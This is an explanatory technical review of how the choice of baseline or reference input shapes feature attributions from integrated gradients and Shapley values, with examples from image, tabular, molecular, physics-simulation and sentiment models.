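Many users of integrated gradients still rely on one fixed reference, often a vector of zeros. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined the consequences for a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. When the reference was a black image, the black parts of a killer whale received no credit, as with the black cat. A reference image of any other single colour likewise gives no credit to the parts of a photograph that match it.

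They also give a medical example in which a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is zero, which would be fatal. With zeros as the reference, blood sugar contributes nothing to the explanation of the patient's high risk, because the reading equals the reference.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives to a single colour, each with a drawback of its own:

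| Baseline | How to build it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Push every pixel as far from its actual value as possible | Contains a lot of information about the original |
| Blur | Put the original out of focus | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Uniform noise | Choose each pixel at random | Some pixels match the original by chance and get no credit |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the original | The same chance matches |
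| Training images | Average over many real photographs | Needs more samples to settle |

Averaging over many randomly drawn reference images reduces the problem of chance matches, but one then has to choose a distribution to draw from instead of a single image.

To compare the baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified photographs, masked the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how fast the network's score for the right category fell. Training images and uniform noise beat most of the other baselines. Blur did equally well when the test masked pixels by blurring them. The test also has to replace the masked pixels with something, so it may favour a baseline built in the same way. In a second test, which removed a box around the centre of the attributions, all the baselines performed alike and only slightly better than chance, perhaps because the object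 is usually in the middle of the photograph. The researchers did not name a best baseline.

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a similar test on tabular data, using four attribution methods and five data sets on subjects from spam to criminal reoffending. They replaced the most highly attributed features with noise and measured how much accuracy fell. Again, no baseline was best in every case. Gaussian noise and averages over training data generally did well, while uniform noise and maximum distance often did little or no better than a random ranking of the features.

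Uniform noise ranked near the top on photographs and near the bottom on tabular data. Haug and colleagues suggest that evenly spread values poorly imitate real records, whose columns follow very different patterns. In the income model's data, for example, hardly anyone has a capital gain, but nearly every uniformly drawn reference does.

Constant baselines also did well on tabular data. Haug and colleagues had rescaled the continuous features to have an average of zero, so a row of zeros represented the average case rather than a patient with no blood sugar, as in the earlier example. Whether a given vector is a sensible reference therefore depends on how the data were prepared.

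### When the choice seems to matter little

On one of the five tables, a record of card payments used to detect fraud, all the baselines did equally well. Haug and colleagues advise caution about this result because 99.8% of the payments belonged to one class and their test does not account for such an imbalance. Equal results also call for caution more generally, because two explanations can do equally well on the same test and still disagree.

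In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) explain neural networks that imitate physical simulations, including one that predicts how a fluid moves through a porous material from a map of its permeability. They compared two references for a hidden part of the map, zero permeability and the average permeability of that map. They measured quality by how well the attributions predict the network's output when random parts of the map are hidden, with 1 as a perfect score. On the finest grid, their method scored 0.950 with zero permeability and 0.985 with the average, and they conclude that the baseline made no meaningful difference to quality.

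The explanations had almost nothing in common. The median correlation between the attributions under the two references was −0.24. In a second simulation, of a chemical spreading through a material that binds some of it, the median was −0.02. Estimation error is an unlikely cause, because when Stiller and colleagues checked the main estimates against integrated gradients, the median correlation was above 0.95 under each reference.

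The explanations disagree because the two reference points affect flow differently. Setting a hidden cell's permeability to zero blocks flow through it, so most of the credit goes to the few cells that let fluid reach the point of interest. Setting it to the average lets fluid flow everywhere, so the credit spreads over the whole map.

In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) developed a fast way to approximate Shapley values for networks that classify molecules. They replaced the features of hidden atoms with averages, zeros or ones, and they describe the Shapley values as robust to this choice. They base that claim on similarity scores of at least 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match, between the approximation and the exact values *for the same baseline*. These scores show that the approximation works with any of the three baselines, but they are easy to misread as showing that a chemist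 would get the same explanation from each. In fact, the network's outputs for partly hidden molecules varied about 30 times as much with ones as with averages, so the amounts that the Shapley values divide were probably very different.

In some cases the choice of reference makes little difference. Stiller and colleagues note that in their simulations of heat, the average of the field is close to zero, so the zero reference and the average reference are almost the same input. In the loan model, recent accounts ranked first whether the references were all applications or only accepted ones. But neither case shows how to predict when a change of reference won't change the explanation much, beyond the fact that similar references tend to give similar answers.

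### Is the dependence a fault?

One could take these results as a sign that something has gone wrong. An explanation of a model should describe the model, but here the description changes with a setting that isn't part of the model. Much of the experimental work fits this view. Haug and colleagues treat the baseline as something that raises or lowers the quality of an explanation, which implies that some baselines are better than others. A user who saw the two permeability maps without labels would reasonably conclude that at least one was wrong.

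Sarpong and Commey take the opposite view in their 2026 survey of attribution methods. The amount to divide, $f(x) - f(x')$, is undefined until someone chooses $x'$, so dependence on the reference is mathematically necessary. Attributions with different references answer different questions, as they did for "not bad". In their view, it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. Stiller and colleagues also say that different baselines answer different questions, and Merrick and Taly base their procedure on this idea.

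This second view is mathematically correct. It also explains the permeability maps, because plugging a cell and giving it average permeability are different interventions with different effects. But it can justify too many references, because an explanation is useful only if it answers a question someone has. With uniform references, the income model's explanation addresses why this person scores lower than an imaginary person with randomly chosen attributes, which hardly anyone wants to know. Sarpong and Commey themselves call the zero baseline "often pathological", so they do not regard every reference as equally good.

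Explanations can also differ when the question stays the same. Both groups with an average score of 0.67 fit "why not a fairly high score?", just as both sets of narrowly passing applicants in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation fit the official wording for loan refusals. These questions are too vague to have one answer. Reporting a single attribution hides that vagueness, and it would be more accurate to show the spread of attributions or ask the user to be more specific.

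A company can also abuse the freedom to choose a reference. Suppose the moving company has to explain its system to a regulator and uses only male applicants as references. Under version A, every attribution is zero, because the system hires all the men and there is no difference to divide. Under version B, the entire difference is attributed to lifting. These numbers correctly explain why the system hired this man rather than other men, but they don't show that it never hires a woman. Sarpong and Commey, and Stiller and colleagues, recommend reporting the reference along with the attributions, which would at least let the regulator notice that the references include no women.

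However, disclosing the reference doesn't determine which one to use. Merrick and Taly leave that choice to the person who wants the explanation. Many developers of attribution methods have hoped to avoid it by finding a neutral reference, one that contains no information and favours no answer.

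## Can the model's own output identify a neutral reference?

An input that looks empty to a person may still push a model strongly towards one answer. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, gives the example of a classifier that sorts black images from white ones. A black image is a clear case of one class for this classifier. Tan therefore proposes judging neutrality by the model's output. The reference is the input for which the classifier spreads its probabilities as evenly as possible over the classes.

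A neutral output is not enough to identify a neutral reference. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline has a near-zero score, but they warn that an adversarial input can pass this check. Such an input contains small changes chosen to mislead the model, and the attributions may reflect those changes rather than the input being explained. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal, so developers must still decide what "no signal" looks like.

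Training can also make a chosen reference neutral. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) uses a blank molecule with every feature set to zero. Each batch of 99 training examples contained 33 real molecules, 33 blanks labeled positive and 33 blanks labeled negative, so the network learned to give the blank a score of 0.5. Because this method changes the model, it doesn't help explain a model that is already in use.

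Other methods leave the model alone and look for inputs whose output is already neutral. Their developers disagree about which output that is.

### References on the decision boundary

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) defines the neutral value as the output at which the user's decision changes, so it depends on how the model is used. At that value, the output favors neither choice. If a lender refuses everyone with a predicted default risk above 20%, the neutral value is 0.2. For a lender that applies a 50% limit to the same model, it is 0.5.

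Many different inputs can produce the neutral value. Izzo and colleagues narrow them down by requiring the reference to sit at the same percentile on every feature. For a network with a single layer, the search works like this:

1. Give every feature the value that lowers the output most. This is the smallest value in the data if the feature has a positive weight, and the largest if it has a negative weight.
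2. Move all the features together, percentile by percentile. At the 30th percentile, a feature with a positive weight takes the value that 30% of the data fall below, and a feature with a negative weight takes the value that 70% fall below.
3. Stop when the output is close enough to the neutral value.

The output rises continuously during the search, so it must reach the neutral value. The result is an imaginary person at, for example, the 40th percentile on every feature. This treats the features equally but ignores how they are correlated in real people, so the combination may not exist in any real person.

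In a deeper network, the same feature can raise the output through one unit and lower it through another. Izzo and colleagues therefore treat each unit as a small network and work backwards from the output. They find the values that the last hidden layer should have, use those as targets for the layer before it, and continue until they reach the inputs. Each route through the network has its own baseline. Three hidden layers of ten units each give 1,000 baselines, so there is no longer a single imaginary person to show to the applicant.

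Izzo and colleagues tested the method on 100 synthetic data sets and on a sample of credit card clients, some of whom had defaulted. In one test, they replaced features with their baseline values and measured how far the output still was from 0.5. Only the neutral baseline steadily reduced this distance to zero on both kinds of data, but it was bound to reach zero because they had chosen it to have an output of 0.5. Another test is more informative because it replaces the features ranked most important with their averages, whatever the baseline, and then retrains the model. There, references drawn from the data did best on the synthetic sets, and the neutral baseline did best on the credit data. They conclude that the two kinds of reference rank features about equally well.

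*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) also places the reference on the decision boundary, but chooses a different one for each input. The reference should lie within the range of the training data and be the boundary point closest to the input. The search starts at an example and moves towards a randomly chosen example of the opposite class, taking bigger steps the further the output is from 0.5. If it crosses the boundary, it turns towards an example of the other class, and it stops when the output reaches 0.5. The user repeats the search to get many boundary points and picks the one closest to the input.

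The closest point is preferable because a straight line from a distant one may cross the boundary again before reaching the input. Integrated gradients would then add up slopes from several unrelated parts of the boundary.

Morasso and colleagues tried this on four synthetic data sets, the largest of which had 2,500 simulated brain images with 53 informative pixels out of 5,290. In the two-feature cases, their boundary points matched those from an exact method. All the attributions were positive when the reference was the closest point, while a distant reference gave both positive and negative ones. Having only positive attributions follows largely from the geometry and isn't evidence that they are more accurate, though Morasso and colleagues count it as an advantage.

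It can even be a disadvantage. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $w_i$. The shortest way to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so feature $i$ receives this share of the total:

$$\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

The input does not appear in this formula, so every refused applicant would get the same reasons in the same proportions, whatever their income or credit history. This is why the loan applicant compared with the closest passing profile fell short by exactly 5 points on every factor. In a network with a curved boundary the shares vary, but a reference chosen this way still tends to hide anything that counted against the outcome.

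### The average outcome as the neutral point

Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, starts from the question "why does the model predict this value rather than a neutral prediction?" His neutral prediction, $f_0$, is the best guess someone could make without knowing anything about the case. This is the average outcome when the model predicts a quantity, and the set of class frequencies, such as 30% positive and 70% negative, when it predicts a class.

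Many inputs can produce $f_0$ as well. Instead of choosing one, Hentschel averages over all of them in the proportions in which they occur in the data:

$$A(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,IG(X_0, x) \mid f(X_0) = f_0\,\bigr]$$

Here $IG(X_0, x)$ is the list of integrated gradients for the input $x$ with the reference $X_0$. The condition after the vertical bar restricts the average to references for which the model's output is neutral.

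Few real inputs have an output of exactly $f_0$, so the method weights them by how close they come. Input $x_i$ gets a preliminary weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{f(x_i) - f_0}{\tau}\right)^2\right)$$

The bandwidth $\tau$ determines how quickly the weight falls as the output moves away from $f_0$. Hentschel suggests setting it so that 5% of the inputs lie within one bandwidth. The method then adjusts the weights as little as possible so that the weighted average output equals $f_0$. Finally, it computes integrated gradients from each reference and averages them using these weights.

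Hentschel treats this result as the correct answer and measures other references against it. Let $A_Q$ be the attributions with some other reference distribution $Q$. By completeness, they sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output under $Q$, while his own sum to $f(x) - f_0$. Subtracting one from the other gives the total error:

$$\sum_i \bigl(A_{Q,i}(x) - A_i(x)\bigr) = f_0 - \mathbb{E}_Q[f(X_0)]$$

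The total error of a reference therefore equals its gap from neutrality. Even if the gap is zero, the errors for individual features can be large, as long as they cancel out. They count as errors only if the question was about the neutral prediction.

His first experiment shows both kinds of error. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, and both features vary around an average of 0. The average output is 2, but the average input, (0, 0), has an output of only 1. Hentschel's formulas give these attributions for the input (0, 0) itself:

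| Reference | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All inputs, equally weighted | −1.00 | 0 | −1 |
| Neutral inputs | −0.56 | −0.44 | −1 |

Using the average input as the reference leaves nothing to explain, because the model gives the same output there as for this case, even though that output is below the average output. Expected Gradients, which averages over all inputs as references, gets the total right but assigns all of it to $x_1$. The neutral inputs have an average $x_2$ of 0.44, so a case with $x_2 = 0$ is below their average on that feature too.

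On real data, the choice of reference made less difference overall but still mattered for individual cases. For a network that predicts the logarithm of house prices in Ames, Iowa, the neutral prediction corresponds to about $165,000, while a house with average features gets a prediction of about $154,500. The ranking of features by average importance was almost the same with neutral references as with all houses or the average house. But the most important feature was different for 17–20% of individual houses.

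Another experiment used 1,797 small images of handwritten digits. The most important pixel was the same under neutral references and Expected Gradients in only about 55% of the test images. Neutrality is also harder to achieve here because each of the ten digits must have a probability of roughly 10%. The network was nearly always confident, typically giving the correct digit a probability of about 94%. Yet the neutral reference spread its weight over the equivalent of 341 of the 1,257 training images. Presumably, the network classified most of those images with confidence, and only their weighted average was neutral.

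*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) makes the same proposal for Shapley values, using real cases for which the model's output is close to its average prediction.

### Starting from a prediction instead of an input

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) first choose a neutral prediction, then find an input that produces it. Like Tan, they define neutral as equal probability for every class, which is 0.1% each for a network with 1,000 classes.

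The method marks waypoints along a path from the network's actual prediction to this even spread. The path is the shortest one under the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. The method then alters the image in small steps so that the prediction follows the waypoints, and adds up the slopes along the way. The final image serves as the reference.

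Martino and Tschiatschek compared their method with ten others on six image networks. One test measured whether the size of the attributions matches the rise in the network's confidence as important pixels are revealed. Their method had the best average score on this test for five of the six networks. A method based on blurring did better on tests that mainly measure how well a method ranks pixels, perhaps because those tests also hide pixels by blurring them.

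The method often fails to reach a neutral image. In a diagnostic run on one network, ResNet-50, the final prediction was about as uncertain as an even split among 90 of the 1,000 categories. That run left out the method's limit on how far the image may change in one step, and the limit tends to leave the result even further from neutral. The attributions still add up to the difference in output between the input and the image the method reached, but that image isn't neutral.

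The altered images can also look too much like the originals. In one example without any smoothing, the network became much less certain while the picture still looked similar to the original. This resembles the adversarial baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about, since a person would still see the object in the supposedly neutral image. Martino and Tschiatschek reduce the problem by favouring smooth changes. That assumption comes from knowledge of images, so the neutral output alone does not determine the reference. They say that text would need a different assumption and separate tests.

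### Balanced reviews and rare anomalies

In a collection with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, all these definitions agree. The decision boundary and the point of equal probability for two labels are both 0.5. The average output is also close to 0.5 if the model is calibrated, which means, for example, that about 70% of the reviews with a score of 0.7 are positive.

They come apart when one outcome is rare. Suppose 1% of a pump's readings are anomalous and a calibrated detector gives each reading a probability of being an anomaly:

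| Meaning of "neutral" | Balanced reviews | Pump with 1% anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| On the decision boundary | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal probability for each label | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average outcome | 0.5 | 0.01 |

An operator would ignore a reading with a score of 0.01 because it is almost certainly normal, but a score of 0.5 is borderline and would worry most operators.

The difference is easiest to see in log odds, where a probability of 0.5 is 0. An ordinary reading with a score of 0.01 is at −4.6, and an alarm with a score of 0.95 is at +2.9. Suppose strong vibration added 4.6 to the alarm's log odds and high temperature added 2.9. A borderline reading, at 0, might have the same vibration but a normal temperature. The alarm is due entirely to temperature when compared with the borderline reading, but to both factors, mostly vibration, when compared with the ordinary one.

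The comparison with the borderline reading explains why the alarm went off rather than narrowly failing to. Someone surprised by an alarm probably wants to know how the pump differs from its usual state, and the average outcome is a better reference for that. This still leaves open which normal readings to use.

Researchers who work on detection sometimes use "neutral" to mean that the thing to be detected is absent. In *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of networks that detect patterns in molecules, the all-zero baseline counts as neutral because every network predicts "no pattern" for it. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) says that an ideal baseline for a medical image differs from the patient's scan only in the features responsible for the prediction, and that its own prediction must be neutral. If the baseline is a healthy version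 of the scan, "neutral" cannot mean a score of 0.5, because a good classifier should give a healthy scan a low score for disease.

### Three ways for a review to be neutral

The agreed neutral output for balanced reviews is 0.5, but very different texts can have that score. A bland review may score 0.5 because it expresses no opinion, and a mixed review because its praise and criticism cancel out. An out-of-distribution string of nonsense may also score 0.5.

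Suppose a model scores reviews in log odds by adding +2 for "superb", +1 for "clever", −2 for "dreadful" and 0 for "Danish". The review "superb acting, clever script" then has a score of +3, or a 95% probability of being positive. Each of these references has a score of exactly 0:

| Reference | "superb" | "clever" |
|---|---|---|
| "Danish acting, Danish script" | +2 | +1 |
| "superb acting, dreadful script" | 0 | +3 |
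| "dreadful acting, superb script" | +4 | −1 |

Every row adds up to +3, but "clever" raises the score in two rows and lowers it in the last, where it replaces a stronger word. A neutral output therefore determines the total to be explained, but not how that total is divided among the words.

Hentschel's method would average over such reviews, weighting each kind by how common it is. If mixed reviews that praise the acting and attack the script were three times as common as the reverse, and there were no bland ones, the averages would be +1 for "superb" and +2 for "clever". The weaker word would appear more important because of what other reviewers tend to complain about.

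The model may also give few real reviews a score near 0.5. A highly confident classifier scores nearly all reviews close to 0 or 1, and the reviews in between are likely to be unusual. Hentschel's suggested bandwidth always covers the 5% of reviews closest to neutral, however far from neutral they are. If fewer than 5% score near 0.5, the bandwidth widens to include reviews that the model classifies with some confidence. The final adjustment then balances positive reviews against negative ones so that the average is neutral, but much of the explanation may still come from references that are not neutral themselves.

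Reviews that people consider neutral don't solve this, because the model's output for them may not be neutral. In a teaching notebook, Christopher Potts trained a simple sentiment classifier with three labels. It recognised 77% of the positive sentences and 70% of the negative ones, but only 10% of the 229 neutral ones, though a better model would presumably recognise more.

None of these methods has been shown to work on text. Hentschel's examples are a formula, images and house prices, and the other methods were tested on tables or images. A neutral review also rarely has a counterpart for each word in the review being explained, which is one reason developers of text models often use blanks or mask tokens instead.

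### Does anyone expect the average?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, question the use of the average prediction as a foil. Common versions of the Shapley value explain why a case received its score rather than the average score. People usually ask for an explanation when an outcome surprises them, so the foil should be the outcome they expected. Kumar and colleagues object that there may be no real case with the average score, and that someone who understands the situation may not expect that score. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises a related concern about inputs, which is that a physical system may never reach its average state.

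They add that the average may not be an outcome anyone wants. In their example, a person's score is $2 - (x - 1)^2$ and the average score is 0. Someone with $x = 1$ has the highest possible score, 2, so the attribution to $x$ is +2. Because $x$ is above its average of 0, this person might conclude that raising it further would raise the score, but any change would lower it.

Hentschel's method uses real cases with roughly the average score, where they exist. The attribution here is still +2 because $x$ is the only feature. The neutral cases lie at about $x = -0.41$ and $x = 2.41$. This person does well because $x$ is higher when compared with the first case, but because $x$ is lower when compared with the second. The average attribution doesn't show these two comparisons, and showing them separately would prevent the mistake.

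The objection that no real case may have the average score also still partly applies. Hentschel requires $f_0$ to lie between the lowest and highest outputs in the data, but there may be no cases with outputs near it. Suppose an extreme version of the pump detector gives 99% of readings a score of 0.001 and the other 1% a score of 0.9. The average is 0.01, but no reading scores close to that. Hentschel's method works in log odds for classifiers, and on that scale, reaching the neutral value requires putting about 25% of the weight on readings that score 0.9. A quarter of the reference for explaining an alarm would then consist of other alarms. Real detectors produce a wider range of scores, so the effect should be milder, but it would be sensible to check how many references are individually close to neutral.

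Hentschel largely concedes that people may not expect the average. He says other questions need other references, and that a refused loan should be compared with accepted applications. He calls such questions "contextual" because they bring in additional information, and reserves "canonical" for the comparison with the average.

That distinction is weaker than it sounds, because the average also depends on choices about context. When predicting a newborn's adult height, Hentschel treats a comparison with the average for girls as contextual, but the average for all the children in a data set depends just as much on who is in it. If a company trains its model on balanced reviews and uses it on a website where 80% are positive, $f_0$ could be 0.5 or 0.8, depending on which reviews are averaged. The scale matters too, since the $165,000 in the housing example comes from averaging the logarithms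 of prices, and averaging the prices themselves would give a higher figure. For a model trained to minimise absolute errors, the best uninformed guess would be the median.

The name is therefore only partly justified. Hentschel's method gives a well-defined reference made of real cases once someone has decided to ask why a prediction differs from the average and has chosen the population and the scale. It is a good default for that question, and he recommends it as a standard for comparing other baselines rather than a replacement for them. It does not show that people have the average in mind when they ask why a review was positive or why an alarm went off.

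## What can stand for a missing word in a sentiment model?

A method that scores individual words has to compare a review with versions that are missing some words. For example, a sentiment model labels the invented review "Gripping from start to finish" as positive. Measuring the effect of "gripping" requires removing it, and the model may need something in its place.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The rest of the network works only with these embeddings, so a developer can change either the text or the embeddings.

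| Stand-in for "gripping" | What the model receives | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "from start to finish" | What if the reviewer had left the word out? |
| Empty text | No words at all | What if the reviewer had written nothing? |
| Zero embedding | A list of zeros in the first position | What if the word's numbers had faded to nothing? |
| Padding token | Filler that normally evens out the lengths of texts | What if filler took up the word's place? |
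| Mask token | A blank of the kind some models learn to fill in | What if there were a word here, but nobody knew which? |
| Unknown-word token | The marker for words outside the vocabulary | What if the model had no entry for this word? |
| Average embedding | The mean of all the embeddings in the vocabulary | What if the word's numbers were all average? |
| Sampled words | "Brilliant from start to finish", "Boring from start to finish" and so on | What if the reviewer had used another word that fits? |

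Developers replace a word with zeros or filler because it is convenient, and they hope the result is close to the effect of leaving the word out. Hardly anyone is interested in the effect of the substitution itself.

### How each one can fail

Deleting a word leaves a readable text, but often one that nobody would write. For example, removing "start" from "Gripping from start to finish" leaves "Gripping from to finish". Deletion also moves every later word forward one place, so the score may change because of the broken grammar or the new positions. Using an empty text avoids broken sentences, but it removes all the words at once, so dividing the credit among them requires partial texts.

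Sundararajan and colleagues justify the zero embedding on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings made of small numbers, so a list of zeros is the limiting case of an unimportant word. But no token has this embedding, and it can cause problems in a network. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports that using zeros as a stand-in during further training of a language model often made the gradients infinite, and that switching to the average embedding stopped this. The average embedding doesn't belong to any token either, and it gives rare fragments and punctuation marks as much weight as common words.

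Researchers disagree about whether padding can stand for a missing word. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) favours it because padding appears with training texts of every kind, which should teach the model that it is uninformative. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that padding is untrained, so its embedding may happen to lie close to that of a real word. Software usually masks padded positions so that the network ignores them, which supports Enguehard's view.

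Even ordinary padding can affect the output. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), padding changed the predicted label in 40% of 29,463 evaluations of classifiers built from GPT-2, an older language model. Position numbering seems to cause much of the effect, which nearly vanished when real tokens kept the same position numbers regardless of padding. But five of the fifteen classifiers then gave every text the same label, which weakens that evidence.

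The mask token comes closer to meaning "some word or other". BERT, a widely used language model from Google, was trained to predict masked words from their context. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses masks as the reference for integrated gradients because they appeared countless times in its model's training. But masking a word may not fully remove its influence. The blank in "___ from start to finish" probably hides a strong opinion, and the model may take that into account. Developers also usually train such a model further on complete, labelled reviews, which may change how it responds to masks. The unknown-word token is even rarer in the training of models like BERT, because they split most unfamiliar words into known pieces.

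### When the model reacts to the stand-in

In all these failures, the altered review is unlike the reviews the model was trained on, so its response to the unfamiliar input can be mistaken for the effect of the missing word.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate this with an extreme case. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains each prediction by masking the word. Every explanation compares the word with a lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training data, so the mask's score depends largely on accidents such as the random seed used in training. If the mask scores 0.9 and "gripping" scores 0.95, the word seems to contribute almost nothing. With another seed, the mask might score 0.1, and "gripping" would seem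 decisive.

Hase and colleagues accept that the measured difference is real, because replacing the word did change this model's output. But they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned about a word from data, and much of this difference comes from something else.

To find out how odd different stand-ins are to a model, researchers removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the loss of accuracy. They tested BERT and the closely related RoBERTa, with ten training runs of each on two data sets. Masks worked well, and so did hiding the position from the part of the network that passes information between tokens. On sentences from film reviews, BERT lost up to 10.45 percentage points more accuracy with zeros than with masks, and RoBERTa lost up to 4.72 points more with deletion than with hiding the position. Accuracy with sampled words was regularly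 more than 10 points lower than with the best method. That may have little to do with oddness, since a sampled word can add its own sentiment.

Their remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts as well. Each training example gets a second copy with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens. This raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between stand-ins, but it lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points. Like training a chemistry network on blank molecules, it doesn't help with a model already in use.

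### Do blank reviews score as neutral?

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured the output for texts made up entirely of masks or entirely of padding:

| Blank text | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All masks | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

They take a score near zero as the goal and conclude that masks are the better reference. That is true for longer texts, but "Gripping from start to finish" has only five words, and neither masks nor padding is neutral at about that length. They don't name the model that produced these scores. Some of the scores are above 1, so they can't be probabilities. If they are log odds, 0.80 means a probability of 69% for one of the labels. By completeness, the words share the difference between the review's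 score and the reference's score, so a reference that isn't neutral changes the total. For a ten-token review with a score of 3, the total would be 2.52 with masks and 2.03 with padding.

Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) got a different ranking in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. Their RoBERTa-based model scores agency, or how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. Its output for masks hardly varied with text length but was always further from zero than its output for zero embeddings. Padding and average embeddings came closest to zero for texts of 10 to 20 tokens and did worse at other lengths. A replacement that is neutral for one model or text length may not be neutral for another.

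The classifier's design also matters. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) uses a mask to shrink embeddings towards zero, and its method requires a blank text to score about equally for every label. The blank text did not do so when the classifier averaged the network's outputs over all positions. Applying the mask again just before the averaging fixed this.

A generative model that judges sentiment from a prompt can also favour one label when the input is blank. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 two labelled film reviews followed by "N/A" in place of a third. The model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, and this value changed with the choice and order of the examples. Their correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the blank input, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A review that scored 70% positive with this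 prompt would drop to 59%. For the blank input, they used an average over "N/A", a mask token and the empty text, and *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) still uses the same three.

The correction makes the chosen blank neutral by definition. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the correction assumes a model given no information should favour no label. This assumption suits a balanced collection of reviews better than an unbalanced one.

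### Which blank gives the best explanations?

Enguehard tested integrated gradients on BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of BERT, using three collections of film reviews. The explanations scored much better with masks as the reference than with padding. Aghababaei and colleagues, whose test texts included sentences from film reviews, however, found that masks were significantly worse than padding, zeros or averages, though the differences were small. They chose zeros, mainly because zeros gave the output closest to zero.

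The two models had different tasks, which may explain the conflict. The tests may also contribute, because they remove highly ranked words and so need their own stand-in. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial words that determined the label and checked whether explanations ranked them first. They list the reference among the settings that can significantly change how well a method does. This evidence does not support a general rule in favour of masks or zeros.

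Enguehard also proposed masking one word at a time. Ordinary integrated gradients move all the words away from the blank together, so the intermediate points may resemble sentences with quite different meanings. His sequential version keeps "from start to finish" in place and moves only the first position from the mask to "gripping". It scored better than the ordinary version in most of his tests, and it did about equally well whether the blank was a mask or padding.

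Because the method satisfies completeness, a word's attribution before rescaling equals the score of the full review minus the review's score with that word masked. Running the model twice gives the same number without gradients. The method also has the weakness of one-at-a-time deletion in the "not bad" example, because the separate effects need not add up to the total. In one comparison on BERT, the sum of the sequential attributions differed from the total by 4.82, compared with 0.30 for ordinary integrated gradients.

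### Replacing a word with likely alternatives

Real words avoid the problem of strange tokens. Kim and colleagues proposed a method in 2020 called input marginalisation, which asks a language model which words could fill the gap and averages the classifier's scores for them. In its simplest form, the attribution of word $i$ is

$$a_i = f(x) - \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w)$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the review without word $i$, and $p(w \mid x_{-i})$ is the probability the language model gives to word $w$ in the gap. The actual method takes the difference in log odds, but plain probabilities are easier to follow.

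Suppose the classifier gives "Gripping from start to finish" a 95% probability of being positive, and the language model makes these invented suggestions for the first word:

| Suggested word | Probability in the gap | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| "Brilliant" | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| "Gripping" | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| "Boring" | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The average score is 0.69, so "gripping" receives 0.95 − 0.69 = +0.26. If the language model's substitutes had all been words of praise, "gripping" would have received almost zero, even though it is the only opinion in the review. The method measures how much a word changes the score compared with the words the language model expects in that position.

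Predictable words therefore get almost no attribution. After "from start to", almost any language model will predict "finish", so the average is nearly the same as the original score. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found this in a real review that called a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. BERT gave "stepping" and "stone" a probability of about 98% each, and both received attributions near zero. The attributions stayed near zero after the researchers replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random numbers, so they provided little information about the classifier.

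Pham and colleagues found no evidence that sampled words work better than simple deletion. In one test they removed the 10% of words that each method ranked highest and retrained the classifier on what was left. Lower accuracy means the method found more important words. Accuracy fell to 74.59% with deletion and to 76.22% with sampled words, and the other comparisons of this kind showed no significant difference. They also explain that Kim and colleagues had reported success because the earlier test replaced words by the same procedure as the method being tested. When the test deleted words instead, the ranking reversed.

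LIME is a popular method that removes many random sets of words and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. It usually removes about half the text, so its inputs are much stranger than a review with one word missing. Filling the gaps with realistic words suggested by BERT did improve LIME in the retraining tests, but it didn't bring LIME's explanations closer to the words people had highlighted.

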